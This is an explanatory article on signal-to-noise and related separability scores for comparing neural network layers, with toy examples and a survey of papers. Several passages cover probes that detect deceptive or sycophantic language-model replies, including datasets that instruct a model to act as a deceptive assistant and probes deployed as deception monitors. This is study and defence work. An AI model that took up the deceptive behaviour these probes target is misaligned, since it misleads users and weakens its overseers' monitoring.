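# Signal-to-noise and other separability scores for comparing the layers of a neural network

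## What does it mean to compare layers by how well they separate two sets of inputs?

A separability score measures how far apart two groups of data points lie, relative to how widely each group scatters. In neural networks, the data points are usually activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. The network computes them in successive stages called layers. A researcher runs the network on two labelled sets of inputs, such as true and false statements, and computes the score once for each layer. The curve of score against layer number is the layer profile. Researchers use it to identify the depth at which a concept becomes readable and to pick a layer to work on. Many of the scores are signal-to-noise ratios, in which the difference between the groups is the signal and the scatter within them is the noise.

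Most recent work of this kind concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's contribution stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it, which is one reason neighbouring layers tend to get similar scores.

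Below, an activation is the residual-stream vector after one layer, either at one token position or averaged over several. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so each input yields 32 activations of 4,096 numbers each.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose the two sets of inputs, often called classes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made true and false statements from simple templates, such as that a city is in some country or that one number is larger than another ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Ideally, the sets differ only in the concept of interest. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, came close to this for deception. The two inputs in each of their pairs contain the same true fact, cut off five words before the end, and differ only in the opening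 instruction, which tells the model that it is either an honest assistant or a deceptive one.

If the two sets also differ in some way other than the property being studied, a layer can score high by separating them on that other difference. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) used questions from several existing collections, and classifiers meant to recognise the kind of reasoning picked up the format of the collection instead. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of their city statements correlated at 0.85 with the probability a large language model gave to the text, so a score on those statements alone might measure likelihood rather than truth. The correlation was −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted, which is a good reason to include both versions.

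Next the researcher runs the model on every input and stores the activations. A single run gives the activations at every layer, but the researcher has to choose which token position to read. In these models a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole input. *DISCO* (2025) uses the last position for that reason. Even a small change in position can affect the results. Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the punctuation mark that closes the statement. When they read it at the last word instead, the strongest pattern sometimes came from the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

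Pooling combines several token positions instead of using just one. Mean pooling averages over the chosen tokens, while attention pooling learns how much weight to give each. Bajwa and Poesio compared these with using the last token alone and found no general winner. Methods that used every token did best at identifying high-stakes conversations, since the stakes depend on the whole conversation. The last token did better than averaging at identifying sycophantic replies (replies that agree with a user's false claim). In their data, these differed from candid replies mostly in the final content word, and averaging diluted that difference.

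At each layer the researcher now has two clouds of points. A toy case with two numbers per activation shows what there is to measure:

- Class A: (3, 3), (3, −3), (5, 3), (5, −3)
- Class B: (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3), (−1, −3)

The class mean is the average point of a cloud, here (4, 0) for A and (0, 0) for B, so the means lie 4 apart. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In both classes it is 1 for the first number and 9 for the second, which makes each cloud tall and narrow. The covariance is a table of these variances and of how much each pair of numbers rises and falls together (zero in this example).

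The covariance gives the variance along any direction, which is the variance of the points after projecting them onto a line in that direction. Along the horizontal line, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1, and the means are four standard deviations apart. Along the vertical line, the means coincide, so the separation is zero. Along the diagonal, the variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the means are 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 apart, so the separation is 2.83/√5 ≈ 1.26 standard deviations.

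The last step is to reduce each layer's two clouds of points to one number and plot the results. The scores differ mainly in what they count as noise. The vertical variance of 9 doesn't affect how well the clouds separate along the horizontal line, but some formulas still count it as noise.

### Probes, accuracy and AUROC

The usual alternative to a formula is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the class from the activations of one layer. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. This places a flat boundary between the clouds. In the toy case, a weight of 1 on the first number, 0 on the second and a threshold of 2 classify all eight points correctly. Logistic regression is usually used to find the weights, adjusting them step by step to improve the predictions. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering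 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, it can therefore find a better separating direction than the line through the two class means.

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe classifies correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random member of one class gets a higher total than a random member of the other. Suppose three deceptive replies get totals of 2, 5 and 7, and three honest ones get 1, 3 and 4. The deceptive reply has the higher total in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78; guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold of 3.5, the accuracy is 4 out of 6. Raising the threshold to 10 lowers the accuracy to 3 out of 6 but doesn't change the AUROC. Bajwa and Poesio preferred AUROC because no single threshold suited both of their kinds of probe, or both familiar and unfamiliar data.

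Any such figure depends on the inputs used to compute it. Training data are the examples used to set the weights. Validation data are used to make choices, such as which layer to use. Test data are for the final evaluation, which the researcher should run only once, after making all the choices. A common split puts 80 per cent of the examples into training. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the training data into several parts, holds out each in turn, fits on the rest and averages the scores on the held-out parts.

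### What researchers do with a profile

One use of these comparisons is to describe how separability changes with depth. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a probe at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The probe's error was 0.99 on the raw image, 0.76 after the seventh of the network's sixteen blocks and 0.31 after the last. In language models, separability often changes with depth in a different way. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, probed nine models on nine datasets. Accuracy on statements about cities rose steeply in the lower layers and then levelled off, while accuracy on two reasoning datasets tended to peak in the middle layers and then fall. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) found that the first layers were best for extracting the name of a news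 source from a query, presumably because the name appears in the query itself.

When separability scores rise from one layer to the next, information is becoming easier for a simple method to read. The later layer has not gained information, since Alain and Bengio note that a layer cannot add information about the input that its predecessor lacked. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph helps a person who needs to recognize the lion and run. The scores also do not identify which layer computed the result, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this second problem by subtracting each layer's input from its output and probing only the difference.

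A second use is to choose the layer for a probe that will be deployed, for example as a monitor for deception. The last layer is often a poor choice, even though it is the obvious default. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that intermediate layers gave stronger features across 32 text-embedding tasks. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) ranks layers with a signal-to-noise formula to build a detector of hallucinations (fabricated answers). It also penalises layers that resemble those already chosen, because the top-ranked layers tend to be near-identical neighbours.

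The remaining use is choosing a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) treats the layers where probe accuracy peaks as the best candidates. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) instead steers at layer 40, midway along a plateau of high accuracy, so that half the network comes after the change and can act on it. Bajwa and Poesio chose their steering layers by a separate test of effect, and for two of their three behaviours those layers came well before the best layer for detection.

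### Why use a formula at all?

A closed-form score comes directly from a fixed formula, without repeated adjustment to fit the data. The simplest ones need only the averages and variances of the stored activations. By contrast, logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation on a 32-layer model takes 160 separate fits, which is manageable for one concept but adds up over dozens of datasets and several models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), for instance, computed a signal-to-noise score for every combination of layer and dataset, with 38 datasets and six models, in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*.

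To train a probe, the researcher must also decide how strongly to penalise large weights, when to stop fitting and whether to rescale the activations first. These choices vary between papers, so two profiles may differ for reasons unrelated to the network. Using a formula removes the fitting choices, but the researcher must still choose the formula and decide whether to rescale the activations.

Bajwa and Poesio chose their detection layers by measuring the cross-validated AUROC of a probe whose weights are the difference between the two class means, so it requires no fitting. They also plotted the logistic-regression curve as a check.

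### Where the scores come from

The idea is much older than neural networks. In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1936) analyzed four measurements per flower for fifty irises from each of three species. He looked for the weighted sum of the four measurements that would make the difference between species means largest relative to the standard deviation within species, as Mardia (2023) recounts in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*. The problem is the same at each layer of a language model, with inputs instead of flowers and 4,096 numbers instead of four. Fisher (1938) connected the method to earlier work by Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, after whom one of the distances now in use is named.

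Some of the vocabulary also comes from signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the 1940s and early 1950s to describe how well a receiver can distinguish a signal from noise. Psychologists soon applied it to human perception. D-prime, the gap between two means in units of standard deviation, comes from this theory, and so does the ROC curve, which AUROC measures the area under.

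Alain and Bengio applied these ideas to the layers of a neural network in 2016, using a separate probe for each layer. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, and insisted that the measurement must not influence the model. Marks and Tegmark's later "mass-mean" probe uses the difference between class means as its direction. With a correction for covariance, it is the same as linear discriminant analysis, the method that grew out of Fisher's paper.

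### The sample and the inputs still to come

A score describes the activations used to compute it, but researchers nearly always want to know about new inputs. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) selects layers by how well a steering vector classifies the same dataset used to compute the vector, so the result describes only that dataset. *DISCO* measures a similar classifier on validation data instead, and Bhattarai and Alhanai compute their score on one half of each dataset and measure the effect of steering on the other.

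A layer can separate the sample far better than it separates new inputs, because activations have so many dimensions. A straight line can separate any two-way labeling of three points on a sheet of paper, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. Similarly, a flat boundary can separate any two-way labeling of 4,097 points in general position in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception pairs from 306 facts, giving 612 activations per layer, so some flat boundary would almost certainly fit them perfectly even if the labels were random. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from probes overfitted in this way would be meaningless. Picking the best of many layers adds a further bias, usually a smaller one. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the peak accuracy exceeded that of a layer chosen on held-out data by 0.001 to 0.019.

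Testing on held-out examples guards against both problems as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe reached a cross-validated AUROC of 1.000 at layer 12. In a second dataset, the answers were again identical, and only the instructions before them made them honest or deceptive. Their best probe scored 0.992 there. In a third, the model played a character with a motive to lie and the answers themselves differed, and the best score was 0.706. No split of the original 306 facts could have revealed that drop, because every part would have had the same format.

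## How are the signal-to-noise scores defined?

Every score in this family depends on the mean and covariance of each class. Below, Δ is the vector from one class mean to the other, and its length ‖Δ‖ is the distance between the means. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the two classes, and Σ is their average. The trace of a covariance, written tr, is the sum of the variances on its diagonal, so tr Σ₁ is the total variance of the first class.

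Three imaginary layers, each with two numbers per activation, show how the scores differ. At all three, Δ = (2, 0), so the class means lie 2 apart along the horizontal axis. Within each layer, the two classes have the same covariance.

- Layer A has variance 1 horizontally and 100 vertically. Its clouds are very tall and narrow.
- Layer B has variance 4 in both directions. Its clouds are round.
- Layer C also has variance 4 in both directions, but its two numbers rise and fall together, with a covariance of 3.6. Its clouds are long, thin ellipses tilted at 45 degrees.

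### Scores that count all the variance

The trace SNR is the squared distance between the class means, divided by the sum of the two classes' total variances:

trace SNR = ‖Δ‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂)

Bhattarai and Alhanai call this formula the signal-to-noise ratio. *When Answers Stray from Questions* ranks layers with the same formula but calls it a Fisher score. Its implementation approximates each covariance matrix by its diagonal, which doesn't change the score because a trace uses only the diagonal.

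Layer A scores 4/(101 + 101) ≈ 0.02, because the vertical variance of 100 dominates the denominator. Layer B scores 4/(8 + 8) = 0.25. Layer C also scores 0.25, because the trace does not include its off-diagonal covariance of 3.6.

The trace Fisher ratio, tr(S_B)/tr(S_W), is the between-class scatter divided by the within-class scatter. The between-class scatter, tr(S_B), is the squared distance from each class mean to the overall mean, multiplied by the number of examples in that class and summed over all classes. The within-class scatter, tr(S_W), is the sum of the squared distances from every example to its own class mean. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) compute the ratio at each of the 24 main layers of TabPFN-3, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data.

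For two classes of n examples each, the overall mean is halfway between the class means, at a distance of ‖Δ‖/2 from both. So

tr(S_B) = 2n × ‖Δ‖²/4 = n‖Δ‖²/2

tr(S_W) = n(tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂)

The n cancels, so the ratio is exactly half the trace SNR. It is 0.01 for layer A and 0.125 for layers B and C.

The factor of one half holds only for classes of equal size. If a share p of the examples belongs to one class, and the two classes have the same total variance, the trace Fisher ratio is 2p(1 − p) times the trace SNR. With a 90:10 split, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The imbalance doesn't move the peak of a layer profile, since the split is the same at every layer. But two datasets with identical geometry can get different values because one has fewer positive examples. Gong and colleagues also report the last layer's ratio divided by the first layer's, which cancels the p(1 − p) term.

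Research on image classifiers often uses the same quantity upside down. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, studied neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's last internal layer to bunch each class tightly around its mean as training goes on. Their class-distance normalized variance is

CDNV = (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂) / (2‖Δ‖²) = 1 / (2 × trace SNR)

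Low values now mean good separation, so the best layer is at the bottom of the curve. Layer A gets about 25, and layers B and C get 2.

With two classes, the CDNV and the trace SNR always rank layers in the same order. With more classes, researchers average over pairs of classes, and the order can change because the average SNR mostly reflects the pair that is easiest to separate, while the average CDNV mostly reflects the hardest. Suppose the trace SNR at one layer is 0.1 for one pair of classes and 10 for another, and at a second layer it is 1 for both. The average SNR is 5.05 at the first layer and 1 at the second, so the first looks better. The average CDNV is about 2.5 at the first and 0.5 at the second, so by that score the second looks better.

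The definition has also changed under the same name. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, put the variance of only one class in the numerator and dropped the 2 from the denominator. If the classes have total variances of 2 and 18 and their means are 2 apart, the older formula gives 2.5, while the newer one gives 0.5 or 4.5, depending on which class comes first. Averaging the newer score over both orders gives the older score, so the change affects only scores computed for a single pair in a single order.

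### Variance along one line

D-prime ignores all the variance that doesn't lie along the line of interest. For the difference-of-means direction,

d' = ‖Δ‖ / s, where s² = ΔᵀΣΔ / ‖Δ‖²

Here s² is the average of the two classes' variances along that line. In practice, the means and variances of the projected activations are enough, so the matrix isn't needed. The horizontal standard deviation is 1 at layer A, so d' = 2/1 = 2. It is 2 at layers B and C, so d' = 2/2 = 1.

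*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) rescales the line so that one class mean sits at −1 and the other at +1. The gap between the means is then always 2, so d' is 2 divided by the standard deviation. It falls from 4 to 1 as the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 2. The paper uses a single layer of one model. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) computes the same d' at 22 layers of three models to choose where to steer. It uses the activations that supply the steering vector, so computing d' requires no further runs of the model.

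When the two classes have different variances along the line, these papers average the variances and take the square root. Another convention averages the standard deviations. If the means are 4 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the first convention gives a score of 4/√5 ≈ 1.79 and the second gives 4/2 = 2.

A value of d' is also hard to interpret without knowing the direction along which it was computed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computes it along three directions: the difference of means, the weights of a logistic-regression probe and the linear discriminant analysis direction. These can give quite different values at the same layer.

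The trace SNR and d' have the same numerator once d' is squared, which makes the conversion short:

trace SNR = (d'² / 2) × (variance along the line / total variance)

The trace SNR is d'²/2 times the fraction of the variance that lies along the line between the means. At layer A, d'²/2 is 2 and the fraction is 1/101, so the trace SNR is about 0.02. At layer B, d'²/2 is 0.5 and the fraction is 1/2, so the trace SNR is 0.25. Because the fraction can't exceed 1, the trace SNR can't exceed d'²/2, and the two are equal only if all the variance lies along that line.

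This conversion also shows that classes can be well separated even when the trace SNR is tiny. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and the noise is equally large in every direction, each direction has only 1/4,096 of the noise variance, and a d' of 2 corresponds to a trace SNR of about 0.0005. A trace SNR of 0.25 would correspond to a d' of about 45, compared with a d' of 1 at layer B. Real activations concentrate their variance in far fewer directions, but the number of directions still affects the trace SNR and has no direct effect on d'.

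Some papers prefer a ratio that stays between 0 and 1. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, rank layers for steering partly by "discriminability". As Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, write it out, this is the between-class scatter along the difference-of-means direction divided by the total scatter along it. With n examples per class, the between-class part is n‖Δ‖²/2 and the within-class part is 2ns². Dividing both by ns²/2 gives

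between / (between + within) = d'² / (d'² + 4)

A d' of 1 becomes 0.2, a d' of 2 becomes 0.5 and a d' of 4 becomes 0.8. The order of the layers stays the same, but differences between high values shrink. Raising d' from 6 to 10 increases the ratio only from 0.90 to 0.96, so d' can still be rising when the ratio looks flat.

One measure of neural collapse belongs here too, although it looks more like the CDNV. Papyan and colleagues, who described neural collapse in 2020, multiplied the within-class covariance by the pseudo-inverse of the between-class covariance, took the trace and divided by the number of classes. (A pseudo-inverse inverts a matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero.) With two classes, the between-class covariance is nonzero only along the line between the means, so variance in all other directions drops out and the measure reduces to 2/d'².

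Galanti and colleagues called their CDNV "essentially the same" as Papyan's measure, which is fair for their purpose because both fall to zero when each class collapses onto its mean. But treating them as the same can be misleading when comparing layers. Papyan's measure is 0.5 at layer A and 2 at layer B, so A looks more collapsed, while the CDNV is about 25 at A and 2 at B, so A looks much less collapsed.

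### One coordinate at a time

The per-coordinate Fisher score treats each of the numbers in an activation separately. For coordinate j, it is the squared difference between the class means on that coordinate, divided by the sum of the two classes' variances on it:

f_j = Δ_j² / (σ²₁ⱼ + σ²₂ⱼ)

*When Answers Stray from Questions* adds a very small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when a coordinate never varies. After choosing its layers by trace SNR, it ranks the coordinates within each layer by f_j and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total.

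Summing f_j over all the coordinates gives a score for the whole layer. Layer A gets 4/2 + 0 = 2, while B and C both get 4/8 + 0 = 0.5. This sum ranks layer A first, while the trace SNR ranks it last, even though both use the same signal and noise values. The rankings differ because the sum of f_j divides signal by noise on each coordinate and then adds the ratios, whereas the trace SNR adds up the signal and the noise separately and then divides the totals.

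The trace SNR is an average of the f_j, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total variance. The noisiest coordinates therefore have the most influence, whether or not they are related to the concept. At layer A, the vertical coordinate has an f_j of 0 and a weight of 100/101, and the horizontal coordinate has an f_j of 2 and a weight of 1/101.

The sum of f_j has its own limitation. It gives B and C the same value because it uses the variance of each coordinate but not how the coordinates vary together, which is the only way those two layers differ.

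### The best direction

Each of the weighted sums that Fisher compared corresponds to a direction w, and the separation along it is

d'(w) = |wᵀΔ| / √(wᵀΣw)

The top is the gap between the means along w, and the bottom is the standard deviation along w. The Mahalanobis distance is the largest value that any direction can give:

Mahalanobis distance = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), reached at w = Σ⁻¹Δ

To see why, we can stretch and squeeze the space until the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The vector between the means then becomes Σ^(−1/2)Δ. Because the noise is now equal in all directions, the best direction points from one mean to the other, and the separation along it is the distance between them, the square root of ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. Converted back to the original space, this direction becomes Σ⁻¹Δ, the direction that linear discriminant analysis uses.

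At layer B the noise has equal variance in every direction, so the best direction is the difference of means, and the Mahalanobis distance and d' are both 1. At layer A both are 2. The variance there is very unequal across directions, but the line between the means runs along the narrow axis of the clouds, so no other direction would separate them better.

At layer C the best direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). In words, the rule takes the horizontal number and subtracts 0.9 times the vertical one. The vertical number has the same mean in both classes, so subtracting it leaves the gap of 2 intact. But the two numbers share most of their noise, so the subtraction removes most of it:

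4 + 0.81 × 4 − 2 × 0.9 × 3.6 = 0.76

The variance falls from 4 to 0.76, so the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.87 and the separation rises from 1 to 2/0.87 ≈ 2.29. Similarly, a second microphone that picks up only the hum of a room is useful because an engineer can subtract its signal from the first microphone's.

The gain depends on the correlation r between the two numbers, which is 3.6/4 = 0.9 here. For a layout like layer C's, the best direction multiplies d' by 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.15 at a correlation of 0.5, 2.29 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. So a few strongly correlated coordinates can make a large difference, which d' along the difference-of-means line does not show. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* illustrates this with two clouds that overlap heavily along the line between their means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

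Since the Mahalanobis distance is a maximum over all directions, the scores fall into a fixed order at any layer:

2 × trace SNR ≤ d'² ≤ (Mahalanobis distance)²

All three scores are equal only when the scatter lies entirely along the line between the means. The ratio between trace SNR and the squared Mahalanobis distance is the same at every layer if the noise is isotropic (equally large in all directions) and the two classes share it. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) states this condition when it proposes the trace Fisher ratio as a check on its choice of layers. Layer B satisfies the condition, but layers A and C don't, and real activations generally don't either.

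The Mahalanobis distance comes closest to what a well-trained linear probe can achieve, but it is the hardest of these scores to compute. Unlike the trace SNR and d', it requires the inverse of Σ, and a covariance matrix estimated from 600 activations of 4,096 numbers each has no inverse. Researchers then have to modify the estimate, and the score depends on how they modify it.

### Why the three layers change places

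| Score | What counts as noise | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace SNR | All variance | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trace Fisher ratio | All variance | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| CDNV (lower is better) | All variance | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| d' along the difference of means | Variance along that line | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Between/total along the same line | Variance along that line | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
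| Sum of per-coordinate scores | Each coordinate's variance, ignoring correlations | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Variance that no linear rule can cancel | 2 | 1 | 2.29 |

Layer A ranks last by trace SNR, first by d' and second by Mahalanobis distance. Δ is (2, 0) at all three layers, so the rankings differ only because of the shape of the clouds. A large variance at right angles to Δ lowers A's score in the top three rows only, and a correlation that a linear rule can exploit raises C's score in the bottom row only.

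A common way of building datasets produces something like layer A. In many steering experiments, the model answers Yes or No to a question about a statement, and the answer that matches the behaviour is Yes for half the statements and No for the other half. Nguyen and colleagues model the difference between the matching and non-matching activations as a behaviour term plus a term for the answer word. Because the two answers are balanced, the answer-word terms cancel when the class means are computed. They don't cancel within a class, which still contains both words and so splits into two lobes.

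If Yes answers are at +10 on the vertical axis and No answers are at −10, the vertical variance is 100, as at layer A. Including the vertical axis lowers the trace SNR from 4/(1 + 1) = 2 to 0.02. D-prime stays at 2 because the mean difference is perpendicular to this answer-word axis. Nguyen and colleagues prove that removing an answer-word axis perpendicular to the mean difference also leaves the between/total ratio unchanged.

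D-prime is unaffected by the variance along the answer-word axis only when the mean difference is at right angles to that axis. If the mean difference tilts about 6 degrees toward the axis, with its length still 2, the variance along its line rises from 1 to 1.99, because the line now picks up a hundredth of the vertical variance, and d' falls from 2 to 1.42. The Mahalanobis distance barely changes, at 1.99, because it uses the best direction, which can differ from that of the mean difference and avoid the noisy axis. In a real network, Δ is never exactly at right angles to every irrelevant direction, so a few directions with very large variance can lower d' as well as the trace SNR.

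All these scores also ignore the pairing of inputs. Researchers often build the two classes from matched pairs that share a prompt and differ only in the ending. Whatever the prompt contributes to both activations, such as its topic or format, still spreads each class out and still counts as within-class variance. Nguyen and colleagues show that along any line,

variance of the paired differences = Var₁ + Var₂ − 2 × covariance within pairs

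Suppose a layer has a variance of 4 in each class along the line, class means 2 apart, and a covariance of 3.5 within pairs. The paired differences then have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 + 4 − 2(3.5) = 1, so changing the ending moves most activations in the same direction. But d' is 1, the same as it would be if the covariance were zero.

### Why values from different papers don't match

A ratio labeled "SNR" may or may not be squared. The trace SNR divides a squared distance by a variance, while d' divides a distance by a standard deviation, and each is sometimes called a signal-to-noise ratio. *When Answers Stray from Questions* uses a squared ratio for its layer score, but it measures how far activations shift between general and biomedical questions with an unsquared distance divided by a standard deviation. *Emotion2Skill* omits the square root from the Mahalanobis distance, so its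 value for layer C would be 5.26 rather than 2.29.

For a single dataset, squaring d' exaggerates the peak of a layer profile but doesn't move it. When scores are averaged over several datasets, squaring them first can change which layer scores highest. If one layer has a d' of 1 on one dataset and 5 on another, and a second layer has 3.5 on both, the second has the higher average d' (3.5 against 3), but the first has the higher average d'² (13 against 12.25).

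The term "scatter" causes larger discrepancies because some formulas use sums over examples and others use averages. The choice makes no difference when the numerator and denominator both use sums or both use averages, as in Gong and colleagues' definition. But Chen's lecture notes, *Linear Discriminant Analysis (LDA)*, divide the squared difference between two projected means by s₁² + s₂², where each s² is a sum of squared deviations, although the notes call it a variance. With averages, this ratio equals d'²/2, which is 0.5 at layer B. With sums, it is 0.01 for 50 examples per class and 0.001 for 500. This doesn't matter in the notes because they use the ratio to find the direction that maximizes it, and with equal class sizes that direction is the same either way. However, it would make scores from datasets of different sizes incomparable. By contrast, dividing by n − 1 instead of n when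 computing a variance changes the squared scores by only 2 per cent at 50 examples.

The definitions also differ in their constants. Besides Papyan's measure, Galanti and colleagues list one from Goldblum and colleagues that compares the average variance with the distance of the class means from the overall mean. For two classes, this measure equals 4 divided by the trace SNR, which is eight times the CDNV. Layer B therefore scores 16 on this measure and 2 on the CDNV.

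The values also depend on how the activations are preprocessed. Multiplying all the activations at a layer by the same factor changes none of these ratios, apart from a tiny effect due to the constant in the per-coordinate score. Standardising each coordinate separately does change some of them. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, LayerNavigator's discriminability uses activations with each coordinate standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across both classes together. At layer A, this shrinks the vertical variance from 100 to 1 and raises the trace SNR from 0.02 to 0.67. At layers B and C, it lowers the trace SNR from 0.25 to 0.22, so layer A moves from last place to first.

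D-prime stays the same in this example only because the means differ along a single coordinate. When they differ along several, rescaling the coordinates by different amounts changes the direction of the line between the means and the variance along it, so d-prime can change. The Mahalanobis distances stay at 2, 1 and 2.29 under any such rescaling, because dividing by the covariance cancels the rescaling.

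## What other measures are used, and what do they detect that signal-to-noise misses?

All the signal-to-noise scores start from Δ, the vector between the two class means. If the means are the same, Δ is zero and the scores show no separation, however much the classes differ in other ways.

Two simple arrangements have this property. In the first, class A is a tight cluster and class B forms a ring around it. Both means lie at the centre, yet the distance from the centre classifies every point correctly. The second is the exclusive-or pattern, in which each class consists of two tight clusters:

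- Class A: half the points at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1)
- Class B: half the points at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1)

Both means are (0, 0), but multiplying a point's two numbers gives 1 for class A and −1 for class B.

The Yes/No datasets common in steering research could produce this pattern. Suppose the first number at some layer encodes which answer would match the behaviour (1 for Yes, −1 for No), and the second encodes which answer the text contains. The two numbers are equal for matching answers and opposite for non-matching ones, as in classes A and B. The trace SNR is then zero, although the layer contains enough information to tell the classes apart. The SNR would rise only at a later layer that combines the two numbers.

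*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) shows how a single layer can do something similar. Suppose an activation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both classes, but with a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, changes each class's mean from 0 to σ/√(2π), where σ is the class's standard deviation. The class means become 0.40 and 1.20, and d' rises from 0 to 0.61. If the layer also applies a ReLU to the negative of the activation, the two outputs add up to its absolute value, and d' for that sum is 1.18.

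The effect is large in real images. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, objects appear at varying positions, so the average picture of each category is nearly a uniform colour. A linear classifier on the pixels had an error of 60.5 per cent. One learned layer with an absolute value reduced the error to 28.1 per cent, while a layer designed to shrink the scatter around each mean, rather than to move the means apart, reduced it only to 34.8 per cent. The two kinds of layer did almost equally well on handwritten digits, which have distinct averages because they sit in the middle of the image.

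### Distances and neighbours

One way around the blind spot is to compare distances between individual points. The silhouette score uses two averages for each point: a, its distance to the other points in its own class, and b, its distance to the points in the other class. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the layer's score is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is about 0 when the classes do not differ. In the exclusive-or pattern, half of a point's own class is at distance 0 and half at 2.83, so a = 1.41. The other class is always at distance 2, so s = 0.29, while the trace SNR is 0.

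The silhouette score favours compact classes, so it is misleadingly low for the ring. Two random points on the ring are on average 1.27 radii apart, but each is only one radius from the other class at the centre. The ring points therefore score −0.21, as if they were in the wrong class, even though the classes never touch.

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, designed a distance-based score specifically for comparing layers. The generalized discrimination value (GDV) first standardises each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across both classes, then halves it. With D coordinates and two classes,

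GDV = (average within-class distance − average between-class distance) / √D

The within-class distance is the average distance within each class, averaged over the two classes. The GDV is 0 when the classes have the same distribution and −1 when each class collapses to a single point and the two points differ on every coordinate. Schilling and colleagues illustrate it with two round clouds of points whose means are 1.41 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction, the GDV is −0.72, and with a standard deviation of 1, it is −0.14. The exclusive-or pattern gives −0.21.

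Schilling and colleagues describe the GDV as independent of the number of dimensions because copying existing coordinates leaves it unchanged, but adding coordinates that contain only noise does change it. In a wide layer with weak overall separation, the GDV is roughly −0.7 times the between-class share of the variance, averaged over all coordinates. If only one coordinate out of 4,096 separates the classes, with a d' of 4, the between-class share for that coordinate is 0.8, but the GDV is only about −0.0001. The GDV can detect differences that the trace SNR misses, but a large number of irrelevant coordinates brings both close to zero.

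Nearest-neighbour measures use only the points closest to each point. One is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours that have the same label, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is about 0.5 for two classes of equal size that do not differ. Another divides the average distance to the k nearest points of the other class by the average distance to the k nearest points of the same class. This ratio is about 1 when the classes do not differ and has no upper limit. In both the ring and the exclusive-or pattern, every point's nearest neighbours share its label.

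Nearest-neighbour scores are also less affected than the trace SNR when classes split into lobes. In the Yes/No example with lobes at +10 and −10, a point's nearest neighbours lie in its own lobe, so the distance between lobes doesn't affect the score. If the classes are normal with a d' of 2 along the remaining axis, about 78 per cent of nearest neighbours have the same label, with or without the split.

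The Henze-Penrose statistic applies a similar idea to a tree. It joins all the points with the set of lines that has the smallest total length, then counts the lines that connect points with different labels. Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, use it to compare layers. With n and m points in the two classes and S connections between classes,

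H = 1 − S(n + m) / (2nm)

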